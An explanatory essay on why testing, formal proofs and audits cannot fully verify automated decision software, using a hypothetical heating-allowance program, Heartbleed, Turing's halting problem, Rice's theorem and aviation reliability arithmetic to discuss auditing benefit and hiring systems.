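# The limits of software verification and what they mean for auditing automated decisions

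## What testing, verification and auditing mean

Software verification is the part of computer science concerned with showing that a program does what it should. It matters well outside computing because of automated decision systems, which decide or largely determine an outcome for a person, such as a benefit, a job interview or a debt. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) lists approving loans, selecting taxpayers for audit and granting visas among the decisions that computers have taken over from people. The organisations that build such systems test them, sometimes prove mathematical facts about them, and occasionally let outsiders examine them. These methods find errors, but none can establish that a system will treat every person as its makers or lawmakers intended, for several reasons that apply even to a three-line program.

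### A three-line benefit program

A hypothetical program awards a heating allowance of $100 a month. It reads each applicant's age in whole years, the household's yearly income in whole dollars, and the number of people in the household. Under the benefits office's written rule, an applicant aged 18 or over receives the allowance if the household's income is at most $15,000 plus $5,000 for each member after the first. Everyone else receives nothing.

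That rule is the program's specification: a statement, in words or in logic, of what a program must do. A programmer turns it into code:

```
limit = 15000 + 5000 × (household − 1)
if age ≥ 18 and income ≤ limit then pay 100
otherwise pay 0
```

An invariant is a fact about a program that holds for every input and throughout its run. For example, an invariant of a program that issues payments could be that nobody under 18 ever receives one. Kroll and colleagues treat a specification as the full set of invariants a program should have.

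Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what the tester expected. Suppose the tester enters a 40-year-old applicant in a household of two with an income of exactly $20,000. Computer scientists call the source of the expected answer the test oracle, which can be a rule, a reference program or a person. Here a caseworker works out the answer by hand from the written rule. The limit for two people is $20,000 and the income does not exceed it, so the program should pay $100.

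Suppose the programmer had typed "<" where the code needs "≤". The faulty program pays this applicant nothing, so the test reveals the error. A test with an income of $19,000 would not have revealed it, because both versions pay $100 there. The two versions differ only for adults whose income is exactly at the limit. The invariant about minors is also true of the faulty version, so a proof of that invariant would have been valid but would not have revealed the error.

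A proof of the whole specification would have helped, because it would establish that for every permitted age, income and household size, the program pays $100 if the applicant is at least 18 and the income is at most the limit, and $0 otherwise. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof of this kind. It holds under stated assumptions, including that the hardware and the proof tools (the proof's trusted base) work. The reasoning resembles that of a careful reader. Dijkstra (1969), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave an early example using a two-line fragment that halves one number and may then subtract it from another. He assumed that the invariant held at the start, followed the first line, split the argument into two cases at the "if", and checked that the invariant held again at the end of both. This becomes laborious for longer programs. After proving a simple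 search loop correct, Dijkstra admitted that "the pomp and length of the above proof infuriate me as well", and he did not ask programmers to write out such a proof for every loop.

### Counting the inputs

Testing every possible input, even for a program this small, would mean running it billions of times. With ages from 0 to 120, whole-dollar incomes from $0 to $999,999 and households of 1 to 20 people, there are 121 × 1,000,000 × 20, or 2.42 billion, possible inputs. The misplaced "<" gives a wrong answer for 2,060 of them, fewer than one in a million, so a tester who picks inputs at random will almost certainly miss the error.

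A computer can easily run three lines of code 2.42 billion times. The bottleneck is the oracle, the means of deciding whether each answer is right. A caseworker who checked one answer a minute, day and night, would need about 4,600 years. A second program could do the checking, but then somebody has to establish that that program is right.

A small change to the rule would make it impractical even for a computer to test every case. If the office replaces the yearly figure with twelve monthly ones, each between $0 and $9,999, the possible income histories alone number 10⁴⁸ (10,000 to the twelfth power). At a billion a second, testing them all would take about 3 × 10³¹ years.

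Dijkstra made the same calculation for a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. At some tens of microseconds each, trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so every one had to be right. He concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Exhaustive testing is still impractical on faster machines. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, calculated that a program that only adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and that a modern processor would need 1.35 × 10²² years to try them.

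Dijkstra's remark slightly overstates the case. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a small, finite set of inputs can be tested in full, as Dijkstra knew. But few systems that make decisions about people have such a small set of inputs.

### Reading the code and running it

Static analysis means examining code without running it, either by reading it or by using a tool. Dynamic testing means examining a program by running it. Each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. For example, anyone who reads the second line of the allowance program sees the number 18 and the comparison with the limit, and so knows to test ages 17 and 18 and incomes on either side of the limit. Kroll and colleagues describe how analysts use the conditions in code this way to sort inputs into classes and then test each class.

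Testing with that knowledge of a program's insides is called white-box testing, while a black-box tester sees only inputs and outputs. If someone added a fourth line to the program that refused every household with an income of exactly $13,417, a white-box tester could read it. A black-box tester picking incomes at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it with each test, and even then would see only a refusal. Kroll and colleagues stress that a black-box result reveals little about causes. When two similar applicants receive different answers, the code may contain a deliberate exception, the applicants may fall on either side of a legitimate boundary, or the rule may be very sensitive to small changes. Dijkstra thought it hopeless to demonstrate a program's correctness from the outside, and wanted programmers to structure programs so that their correctness could be demonstrated.

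Reading source code also has limits. A program's behaviour can depend on things outside its code, such as the time of day or the version of other software it calls. For example, programmers have long used the clock to start a random-number generator, so that two runs over the same list of people draw different samples. In machine learning, the decision rule is derived from data, so the source code shows the method of learning but not the rule. Experts also sometimes miss faults that are visible in the code.

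### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source encryption library that many websites use to secure their connections. One of its features, the heartbeat, lets a computer check whether the machine at the other end is still there. The computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other machine sends the message back. OpenSSL's code never compared the stated length with the true length. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the other machine's memory, which might include passwords and encryption keys.

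The faulty code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011, and the project disclosed the flaw, known as Heartbleed, on 7 April 2014. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that the flaw had exposed between 24 and 55 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular. The fix required little more than a length check.

Heartbleed was a common type of error, and many tools look for errors of its kind. Miller, Kupsch and colleagues (2016), in *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis*, ran static analysis tools on the vulnerable code. None found the bug, and they knew of no tool that had found it before the disclosure. Coverity, a leading commercial analyser, reported 151 defects in OpenSSL, but John Regehr, who went through some of them with a programming class, noted that Heartbleed was not one of the 151. Coverity's makers confirmed in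 Black Duck's *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis* that the tool could detect the flaw only after they added a new rule of thumb. Wheeler came across one exception, a free tool called CQual++, but the evidence is thin because it comes from an anonymous user at a government laboratory who reported the find after the bug was public.

Wheeler's explanation of why ordinary tests missed Heartbleed is relevant to every decision system. Most developers test mainly with correct input, because normal users supply correct input and complain when it fails. Many also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. Coverage tools could not flag Heartbleed's missing check, because they only identify existing code that no test has run.

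People eventually found the bug with standard methods. Neel Mehta of Google found it in March 2014 while his team was reviewing the source code. Less than two weeks later, engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs. Code review and testing can therefore find serious errors, but neither gives a date by which the last one will have been found. In February 2026, *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) relayed a report from the security company AISLE that its AI system had found twelve more flaws in the library, three of which had been there since 1998–2000 despite two decades of audits and fuzzing. AISLE was describing its own product, but AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* also quotes OpenSSL's chief technology officer confirming all twelve.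 Better tools will keep reducing the number of undiscovered errors, but no tool can determine for every program whether any remain, a mathematical limit called undecidability.

### When the rule itself is wrong

The published specification for the heartbeat correctly required software to reject malformed requests, but OpenSSL's code did not follow it. Verification looks for this kind of error by checking whether a program meets its specification. Validation checks whether the specification is what users, the public or the law need, so even a flawlessly verified program can fail validation.

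An applicant for the heating allowance might live alone, earn $30,000 between January and September, and then lose her job. In December she would have no income and a cold flat, but her income for the year would be twice the limit, so the program would refuse her, as its specification requires. Legislators who wanted to keep poor households warm in winter would presumably have wanted her to receive the allowance. Tests cannot reveal the problem as long as the written rule serves as the oracle, and a proof of correctness would only guarantee that the program refuses everyone in her position. The specification gap is the difference between a specification as written and the purpose of its writers or of the law.

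Some gap of this kind is hard to avoid because laws are characteristically imprecise, often on purpose, while code is what Kroll and colleagues call a rigid and exact description of itself. There is therefore always room to argue about whether the code matches the law. For example, a statute can let officials and courts decide whether a student who lives away during term belongs to her parents' household, but a programmer who has to store household size as a single number must decide this, perhaps without noticing that it is a legal question.

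### Checks after the decision

Tests, proofs, code reading and validation can all take place before a program handles real applicants. Kroll and colleagues observe that technologists have concentrated on these checks, while courts and oversight bodies are used to reviewing decisions after the fact. Those later checks depend on logs, audits and human review.

A log is a record that a system keeps of its own actions while it runs. A useful entry for the allowance program would give the three inputs, the version of the rule in force, the result and the time. If the entry gave only the result, a reviewer could not tell whether a clerk had mistyped the income. Programmers have to decide in advance what a later investigator will need, and they can guess wrong. Felten and Kroll pointed out in *Heartbleed Shows Government Must Lead on Internet Security* (2014) that attacks using the Heartbleed flaw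 would have left no trace in most sites' logs. A log is also an ordinary file, which someone with access can rewrite to show events that never happened. For this reason, operators of sensitive systems restrict access to their logs or send the entries to a separate machine.

An audit is an examination of a system or its records by someone other than those who run it. *Risk mitigation in algorithmic accountability* uses a stricter definition, which requires an external party with no conflict of interest. One common method is to submit pairs of closely related cases and compare the results, but this is a form of testing, so the auditor still doesn't know how the system handles cases that nobody tried. How much an auditor can learn depends heavily on access. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* recommends that designers take auditors through the system's logic and let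 them try a wide range of typical and atypical scenarios. Even an auditor who has the source code may not know whether the organisation used that code in a given case and used it in the same way for everyone, a property that Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity.

In human review, a person with the power to change an automated decision examines it before or after it takes effect. Of these checks, only human review could get the unemployed applicant her allowance this winter, because a caseworker, unlike the program, can take account of a lost job. But human review usually covers one case at a time, and Kroll and colleagues note that some faults, including discrimination, show up only when decisions about many people are compared. They also note that most people are poorly equipped to examine how a computer reached a decision about them.

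None of these checks is a reason to worry less about the earlier ones. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's warning in the 1990s that the inevitability of bugs was becoming an excuse to stop worrying about faulty software. Kroll and colleagues propose that designers also use the technical tools to build systems that give reviewers the evidence they will later need. That proposal relies heavily on the later checks. If checks before deployment cannot be complete, can later checks make up for the gaps? They would at least have to find the wrong decisions, work out how each one came about and get it changed, including for people who have no idea that a program got their case wrong.

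## What no program can decide about other programs

In 1936, before general-purpose electronic computers existed, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no general method can answer certain questions about computation. Turing's proof concerned whether a program will ever finish. Legal scholars now cite his result, and a theorem that follows from it, to explain why nobody can fully audit decision software after it is written. The mathematics is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than some of these scholars draw.

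### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops. The heating allowance program always halts, because it runs three lines and stops. A program that repeats a step until some condition becomes true will run forever if that never happens. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input.

Running a program can show that it stops, but not that it never will. If it is still running after a year, it might stop a minute later or never. An algorithm for deciding whether programs stop would have to finish and give the right answer in every case.

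Turing's proof that there is no such algorithm relies on the fact that a program's code is a text, and that programs can take texts as input. A spelling checker, for example, can check the file that contains its own code. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives a condensed version of the proof, which runs as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has written a program called Halts. It takes the code of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and outputs "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not.
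2. A programmer can then use Halts to write another program, Contrary. It takes the code of a program p, asks Halts what p would do when given its own code, and does the opposite:

```
Contrary(p):
    if Halts(p, p) = yes then loop forever
    otherwise stop
```

3. The programmer runs Contrary on its own code. If Halts outputs "yes", meaning that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops forever. If Halts outputs "no", Contrary stops at once. Halts is wrong in both cases.
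4. Apart from the call to Halts, Contrary is ordinary code that anyone could write. So Halts cannot exist.

The argument holds however Halts works, whether it reads the code, runs it, or does both. It also applies to human and AI reviewers if computer scientists are right that no physical process can compute more than Turing's abstract machine can. That is a conjecture, but nobody has found a counterexample.

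### Rice's theorem

People usually want to know whether a benefit program pays the right applicants, and rarely whether it halts. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed that questions like the first are no easier to decide than the second.

Rice's theorem is about what a program computes, which one can picture as a table of the program's output for every input, with a blank wherever the program runs forever. Mathematicians call such a table a partial function. A property of these tables is non-trivial if some programs' tables have it and others lack it. The theorem states that for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program's table has it.

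The theorem does not apply to properties of the code as text. A simple program can check whether the code has fewer than 100 lines or contains the word "gender". But no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its output is always the square of its input.

"Never refuses an eligible applicant" is also a non-trivial property. The allowance program has it, if the office's written rule defines who is eligible, and a program that refuses everyone lacks it. Suppose somebody had a checker that could take any decision program and always correctly report whether it has this property. That person could then solve the halting problem. Given any program P and input x, they would write this decision program:

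```
Wrapper(applicant):
    run P on x and ignore the result
    refuse the applicant
```

If P halts on x, Wrapper reaches its second line and refuses everyone, including eligible applicants. Otherwise, it never reaches that line and refuses nobody. Wrapper therefore has the property exactly when P does not halt on x, so the checker's result for Wrapper would show whether P halts on x. Since no algorithm can determine that for every P and x, the checker cannot exist.

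The halting problem also rules out a checker for a stricter property than "never refuses", which a program stuck in a loop has only because it never reaches a decision. The legal scholar Deven Desai gives a similar example in *Algorithms and The Law*. A sorting program that crashes whenever a number appears twice never returns a wrong answer, but it is not a correct sorting program. If the property is instead "pays every eligible applicant", the second line of Wrapper can apply the written rule correctly instead of refusing everyone. Wrapper then has the property exactly when P halts, so the checker would again solve the halting problem.

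The same construction proves the theorem for every non-trivial property. A program that never answers anyone either has the property or lacks it. Some other program must differ from it in this respect, and Wrapper's second line can copy that program's behaviour. Whether Wrapper has the property then depends on whether P halts. The number of possible applicants doesn't matter, because the difficulty comes from P, which may use unlimited time and memory.

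### What checkers can still do

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. The allowance program, for example, has only one condition, so anyone can compare that condition with the written rule to prove that the program never refuses an eligible applicant.

A few individual programs do resist proof. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* describes one that works through the consequences of the standard axioms of mathematics and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the search never ends, but a theorem by Kurt Gödel implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms. The programmer Stefan O'Rear produced a version comparable in size to 100 or 200 lines of Python. A benefits office would have no reason to write a program that ran this search and then refused every applicant if the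 search stopped, but if it did, no proof from the standard axioms could establish that the program never refuses an eligible applicant.

A checker can also work within the theorem's limits by sometimes giving no definite answer. A sound checker approves only programs that have the property, so its approval is a guarantee. A complete checker approves every program that has the property, so it never raises a false alarm. By Rice's theorem, no checker that always finishes can be both sound and complete for a non-trivial property. Because a checker can output "don't know" instead of a wrong answer, Kroll and colleagues slightly overstate the limit when they write that any algorithm of this kind must get some cases wrong.

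For example, a checker could approve every decision program whose code contains no instruction to refuse anyone, and reject the rest. This checker is sound but useless, because it would approve a program that pays everybody and reject the correct allowance program. A better one would examine the conditions that lead to each refusal, approve the program if it could show that no eligible applicant meets them, and otherwise output "don't know". Developers can keep improving such a checker so that it approves more correct programs, but no version will approve them all.

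Another option is to restrict what programmers can write. Many languages have rules that stop a program from adding the number 42 to the text "Hello, World!". Kroll and colleagues point out that some languages, including Java, prevent the kind of memory error behind Heartbleed, although developers often choose other languages for speed. In a language without open-ended repetition, every program halts, and many eligibility rules can be written in such a language. But these guarantees cover only the properties the language's designers had in mind, so a Java program can still refuse people it should accept.

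### Checking every case

If a program has few possible inputs and always halts, someone can check them all. Suppose an office scores each applicant for an emergency heating grant from 0 to 3 on three questions: how cold the home is, how much the cold endangers the applicant's health, and how much the applicant has in savings. Under the written rule, nobody with a savings score of 3 is eligible. Anyone else is eligible if the cold score or the health score is 3, or if both are at least 2. A programmer takes a shortcut and adds the two scores:

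```
if savings = 3 then refuse
otherwise if cold + health ≥ 4 then pay
otherwise refuse
```

There are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, possible inputs, so a caseworker who works out one answer a minute needs just over an hour to check them all. The program is right in the 16 cases where savings are 3. In the other 48, its answer depends only on the cold and health scores:

| | Health 0 | Health 1 | Health 2 | Health 3 |
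|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold 0** | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse (wrong) |
| **Cold 1** | refuse | refuse | refuse | pay |
| **Cold 2** | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |
| **Cold 3** | refuse (wrong) | pay | pay | pay |

Each cell stands for three cases, one for each remaining savings score, so the program wrongly refuses 6 of the 24 eligible combinations. It refuses people in the coldest homes whose health is not at risk, and people at the greatest health risk whose homes are warm. If the programmer changes the second condition to "cold = 3 or health = 3 or cold + health ≥ 4", all 64 answers match the rule. This proves that the corrected program never refuses an eligible applicant, as long as its answer depends only on the three scores and the computer runs it correctly. Auditors can also compare answers across cases, for example to check whether a higher cold score ever turns a payment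 into a refusal.

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, report proofs of similar properties for a larger decision function, which takes scores from 0 to 3 for an AI system's security controls and rates how feasible various attacks on the system are. They say they verified, for all possible scores, that the function always produces a rating on its four-level scale and that the ratings are monotonic, so a stronger control never makes an attack look more feasible. The proofs take the scores as given, but a human assessor assigns them after inspecting the system's files. People also decided which controls count towards which defences. Mistakes at either step would produce wrong ratings that the proofs could not reveal. A caseworker who misjudges how cold a flat is would cause the same problem for the heating grant.

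Exhaustive checking soon becomes impractical as the inputs multiply, as with the allowance program's monthly incomes. At a billion cases a second, a computer would check every combination of answers to 20 questions with four possible answers each in under 20 minutes, but 40 such questions would take about 38 million years.

Programs that store information while they run are even harder to analyze. In principle, an observer can determine whether a program with a fixed amount of memory will halt, because it has only finitely many possible states. The observer records each state, and if one repeats without new input, the program will loop forever. But just 100 bytes of memory can be in 2⁸⁰⁰ different states, a number with 241 digits.

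Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, count the paths through a program's code. A 1,000-line program, which is very short by current standards, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 10³⁰, if it has a two-way branch every ten lines. That is too many to test, but a proof doesn't always have to follow each path separately. For example, suppose a total starts at zero and each of the 100 branches either adds a positive amount to it or leaves it unchanged. A programmer can prove that the total never becomes negative by checking the 100 branches one at a time.

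Such shortcuts depend on the structure of the program, and no method finds one for every program. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* sketches a proof that adds a time limit to Turing's argument. Suppose a program could always predict, in clearly fewer than n steps, whether any given program halts within n steps. A version of Contrary could run this predictor on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what it predicted. So in general, no method can determine what a program will do faster than running it.

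### From the theorem to policy

Kroll and colleagues use these results to argue that designers should build systems that can be checked later, partly by using cryptographic records. They write that because any analysis of finished code is incomplete, observers can never be certain that a system has a desired property "unless that system has been designed to guarantee that property".

Desai has made this case with Joshua Kroll, who was lead author on *Accountable Algorithms*. When presenting it on his own, Desai treats unlawful discrimination as a kind of crash. No tool can detect all possible crashes in all programs, so he concludes that testing an algorithm to show that it does not discriminate is unworkable. He adds that even with a precise specification and the complete system, it is impossible to test whether the system will produce a particular outcome, or whether it already has.

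The theorem does not support these conclusions as stated. It shows that no tool works for all programs, but an auditor may still be able to check a particular one. The heating grant program is a counterexample, because nobody designed it with auditors in mind and a caseworker can still check it completely in an hour. The claim about past outcomes is even weaker, because a program that has already made a decision did so in a finite number of steps. If the office kept the code, the inputs and everything else that affected the run, an auditor can repeat it. Otherwise, the obstacle is missing records rather than undecidability.

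Both scholars qualify the argument elsewhere. Desai says the limit is no "free pass", and that computer science can offer complete guarantees about programs built to be analysable. *Accountable Algorithms* accepts that testing can establish specific invariants for restricted classes of programs. Kroll (2018) describes algorithms as "fundamentally understandable pieces of technology" in *The fallacy of inscrutability*.

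A broader objection is that undecidability is the wrong thing to worry about. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* compares verification to sorting a list. Nobody can sort an infinite list, but we can infer little from that about how hard it is to sort a finite one. Real decision systems run on finite machines, usually with time limits, so in principle an algorithm can answer any precise question about what they compute. Symons and Horner likewise observe that engineers in practice set aside tasks that resemble the halting problem. The obstacle these engineers then face is the number of paths through a program.

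Even before the resources needed for verification become a problem, an auditor often lacks a specification, which no advance in verification will supply. Rice's theorem applies to properties that are already defined, but "does not discriminate" is not yet a property that anyone can check. It might mean that the program refuses women and men equally often, or that it treats equally qualified women and men alike, and a program can satisfy one of these and violate the other. Desai acknowledges this and says that computer scientists need a precise statement of what the law prohibits.

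The objection is largely right, but the recommendation to design for checking still holds, mainly because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker works through a finished proof line by line and always reaches an answer, whereas a search for a proof may never end. An agency can therefore require suppliers to deliver a proof with each program and reject any program that arrives without one. Designers are also in a good position to write these proofs because they know why each part of the code is supposed to work. Kroll and colleagues judge the tools available during design to be far more powerful than those that can be added later. This is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from Rice's theorem, but the time exhaustive checking takes supports it. If a decision depends on only 20 four-way questions, an auditor can check every combination of answers with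 minutes of computing, but using 40 questions or a neural network may make exhaustive checking impossible in practice.

The theorem is more relevant when a program's author has something to hide, because an auditor then cannot assume that the code is easy to analyse. Kroll and colleagues mention the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks innocent but does something malicious, such as miscounting votes. They also cite a back door in Juniper's network security products that went undetected for years despite expert review. Requiring suppliers to prove their claims puts the burden of proof on the people who wrote the code. This does not help with systems already in use that were not designed for evaluation, a problem Desai leaves open. Auditors of those systems have to rely on incomplete tests and whatever records the operators kept.

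## Flight-control software and the testing of rare failures

Incomplete tests can support a claim about how often a program fails, but not that it never fails. For example, a program that answers correctly on thousands of randomly chosen inputs almost certainly fails on fewer than one input in ten. Aircraft engineers needed to know how far this reasoning extends, because a single failure in an airliner's flight controls could kill hundreds of people. Their arithmetic also applies to software that makes decisions about benefits or jobs, although the tolerable error rates are very different.

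### One failure in a billion hours

The usual target for each kind of failure that could destroy an airliner is less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours. American regulators, whose guidance is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), call a failure this rare "extremely improbable". Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* traces the number to the 1970s, when there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide. Assuming aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, or four per ten million hours, the objective became fewer than one per ten million. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that a typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allotted a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

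Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the target reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it means a probability of about 0.1 that a given failure ever happens, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But the official limit excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini objected to exempting software from a numerical requirement when engineers quantified the other risks. They also concluded that nobody could demonstrate that complex software met the target.

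### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a program fails on each randomly chosen input with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
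```

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. A program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. This does not mean there is a 95% chance the true rate is below 0.3%, because that also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

The same rule works for hours of operation. If one machine ran for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure, that would only support a limit of three failures per billion hours at 95% confidence. To support the aviation target at the same confidence, the machine would have to run without failure for about 342,000 years.

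Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether engineers could shorten the test by running many copies at once. They used a requirement ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is again about 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. Testers could rarely afford more than ten copies because fault-tolerant systems were so expensive.

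Developers can also plot how the failure rate falls with each bug they fix and extrapolate to the point where it should be low enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing first finds the bugs that cause frequent failures, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

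They also used Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with prior beliefs. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for some period without failing would give it an even chance of running for as long again without failing. The observer would therefore have to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of another billion.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and wrote that its message was still valid. Cheap computers had made it possible to simulate far longer tests, but testers still needed reason to trust the simulation and the oracle used to check the software's answers. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had been required to fail on no more than one demand in ten million, while the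 limit for the EPR, a newer reactor design proposed for Britain, was one in a billion.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers often guard against hardware faults by installing three copies of a component and using the majority output. Copies of one program would all contain the same errors, so in N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output.

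Using three versions of a program seemed to avoid the impossibly long testing times. If each version fails on one input in a million, a few million tests can show this. If the failures are also independent, two or more versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that at one run per second, the chance of such a failure in any given hour would be about one in 90 million. But if the failures are not independent, that chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

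In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether independence holds by having 27 students each write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system. It read simulated radar reflections and produced 240 intermediate results and a decision on whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared every result with that of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

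Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates imply about 126 if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were conceptual. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by taking one point as the corner of an angle and checking whether the angle is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot to check for 180°. One version failed 231 times for this reason. Another failed 37 times, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases. Littlewood and Strigini explain such overlap more generally by pointing out that some inputs are harder to handle than others. One version's failure on an input is therefore evidence that the input is hard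 and that other versions will fail on it too.

The result also weakens the case for the popular testing shortcut of running two versions of a program on many inputs and accepting any answer on which they agree. This method cannot detect a mistake that both programmers made.

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who had promoted N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that it measured a casual classroom process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the six-page specification described too small a problem. Their own study of six versions had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They added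 that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. In their view, UCLA's 64-page specification was so detailed that it left programmers little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later collected the same kind of data on 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

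The reply is convincing on independence, but voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for groups of three, a roughly seventeenfold improvement. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied and warned against relying on the method where extreme reliability is needed.

A successful experiment could not have justified that reliance either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. Testers could run them for a century and would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. The question is topical again because language models write programs cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*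 (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. Anyone relying on the votes of such versions should first measure how often they fail together.

### From flight hours to decisions

Decision systems make far fewer decisions than flight controls, and in that respect they are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate the difference for their ten-hour requirement, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day would need only 1.3 years. The oracle still limits how fast testing can go, because, as Butler and Finelli warn, checking an answer often takes longer than running the program.

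Suppose a benefits office claims that its program wrongfully refuses fewer than one applicant in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, an auditor needs about 30,000 randomly drawn cases, each with a reliable judgement of what the decision should have been, and must find no errors. If an expert needs an hour per case, that is about 17 years of full-time work. A single wrongful refusal would raise the requirement to about 47,000 cases. If the experts misjudge one case in 1,000, about 30 of the 30,000 judgements will be wrong, ten times the number of real errors expected from a program exactly at the limit.

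An average can also hide a serious problem for a small group. If a program wrongly refuses 1% of a group that makes up 1% of applicants, and makes no other mistakes, its overall error rate is one in 10,000. To support the original claim for that group alone, the auditor needs a sample of 30,000 of its members, which would take about three million random draws from all applicants. This affects any audit that compares groups, including New York City's audits of hiring software.

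| Highest tolerated error rate | Labelled cases with no error | Random draws needed for a group of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |

All these figures depend on future applicants resembling those in the sample. If they don't, the error rate can rise sharply, as it could with the faulty version of the heating allowance program, which refuses adults whose income is exactly at the limit. Suppose 2% of applicants are couples living on a state pension of $19,500, just below their income limit of $20,000. The auditor tests 30,000 cases, happens to draw nobody exactly at the limit, and finds no errors. Then the government raises the pension to $20,000. The code hasn't changed, but the program now refuses all of these couples, so its error rate is at least 2%, or 200 times the maximum error rate that the audit had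 supported.

Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, so an office that moves a tested program to a region with different applicants can't assume it will be as reliable there. Changing the code also makes earlier tests weaker evidence of reliability, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and only more failure-free running can show that it didn't.

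### Auditing a system's confidence

Many machine-learning systems give a probability with each answer, such as a 90% chance that a claim is fraudulent. The system is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims with that score are fraudulent. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) argues that calibration becomes harder to check as systems improve. The paper is an April 2026 preprint by one independent author, so its proofs deserve more caution than established results.

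Wang's main theorem limits how precisely an auditor can estimate a system's average calibration error from m labelled cases. If the system's error rate is ε, no method can guarantee an uncertainty below about (Lε/m)^(1/3) in the worst case, where L caps how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many labels. If the auditor wants the uncertainty to shrink in proportion to the error rate, a system that makes half as many errors needs four times as many labels.

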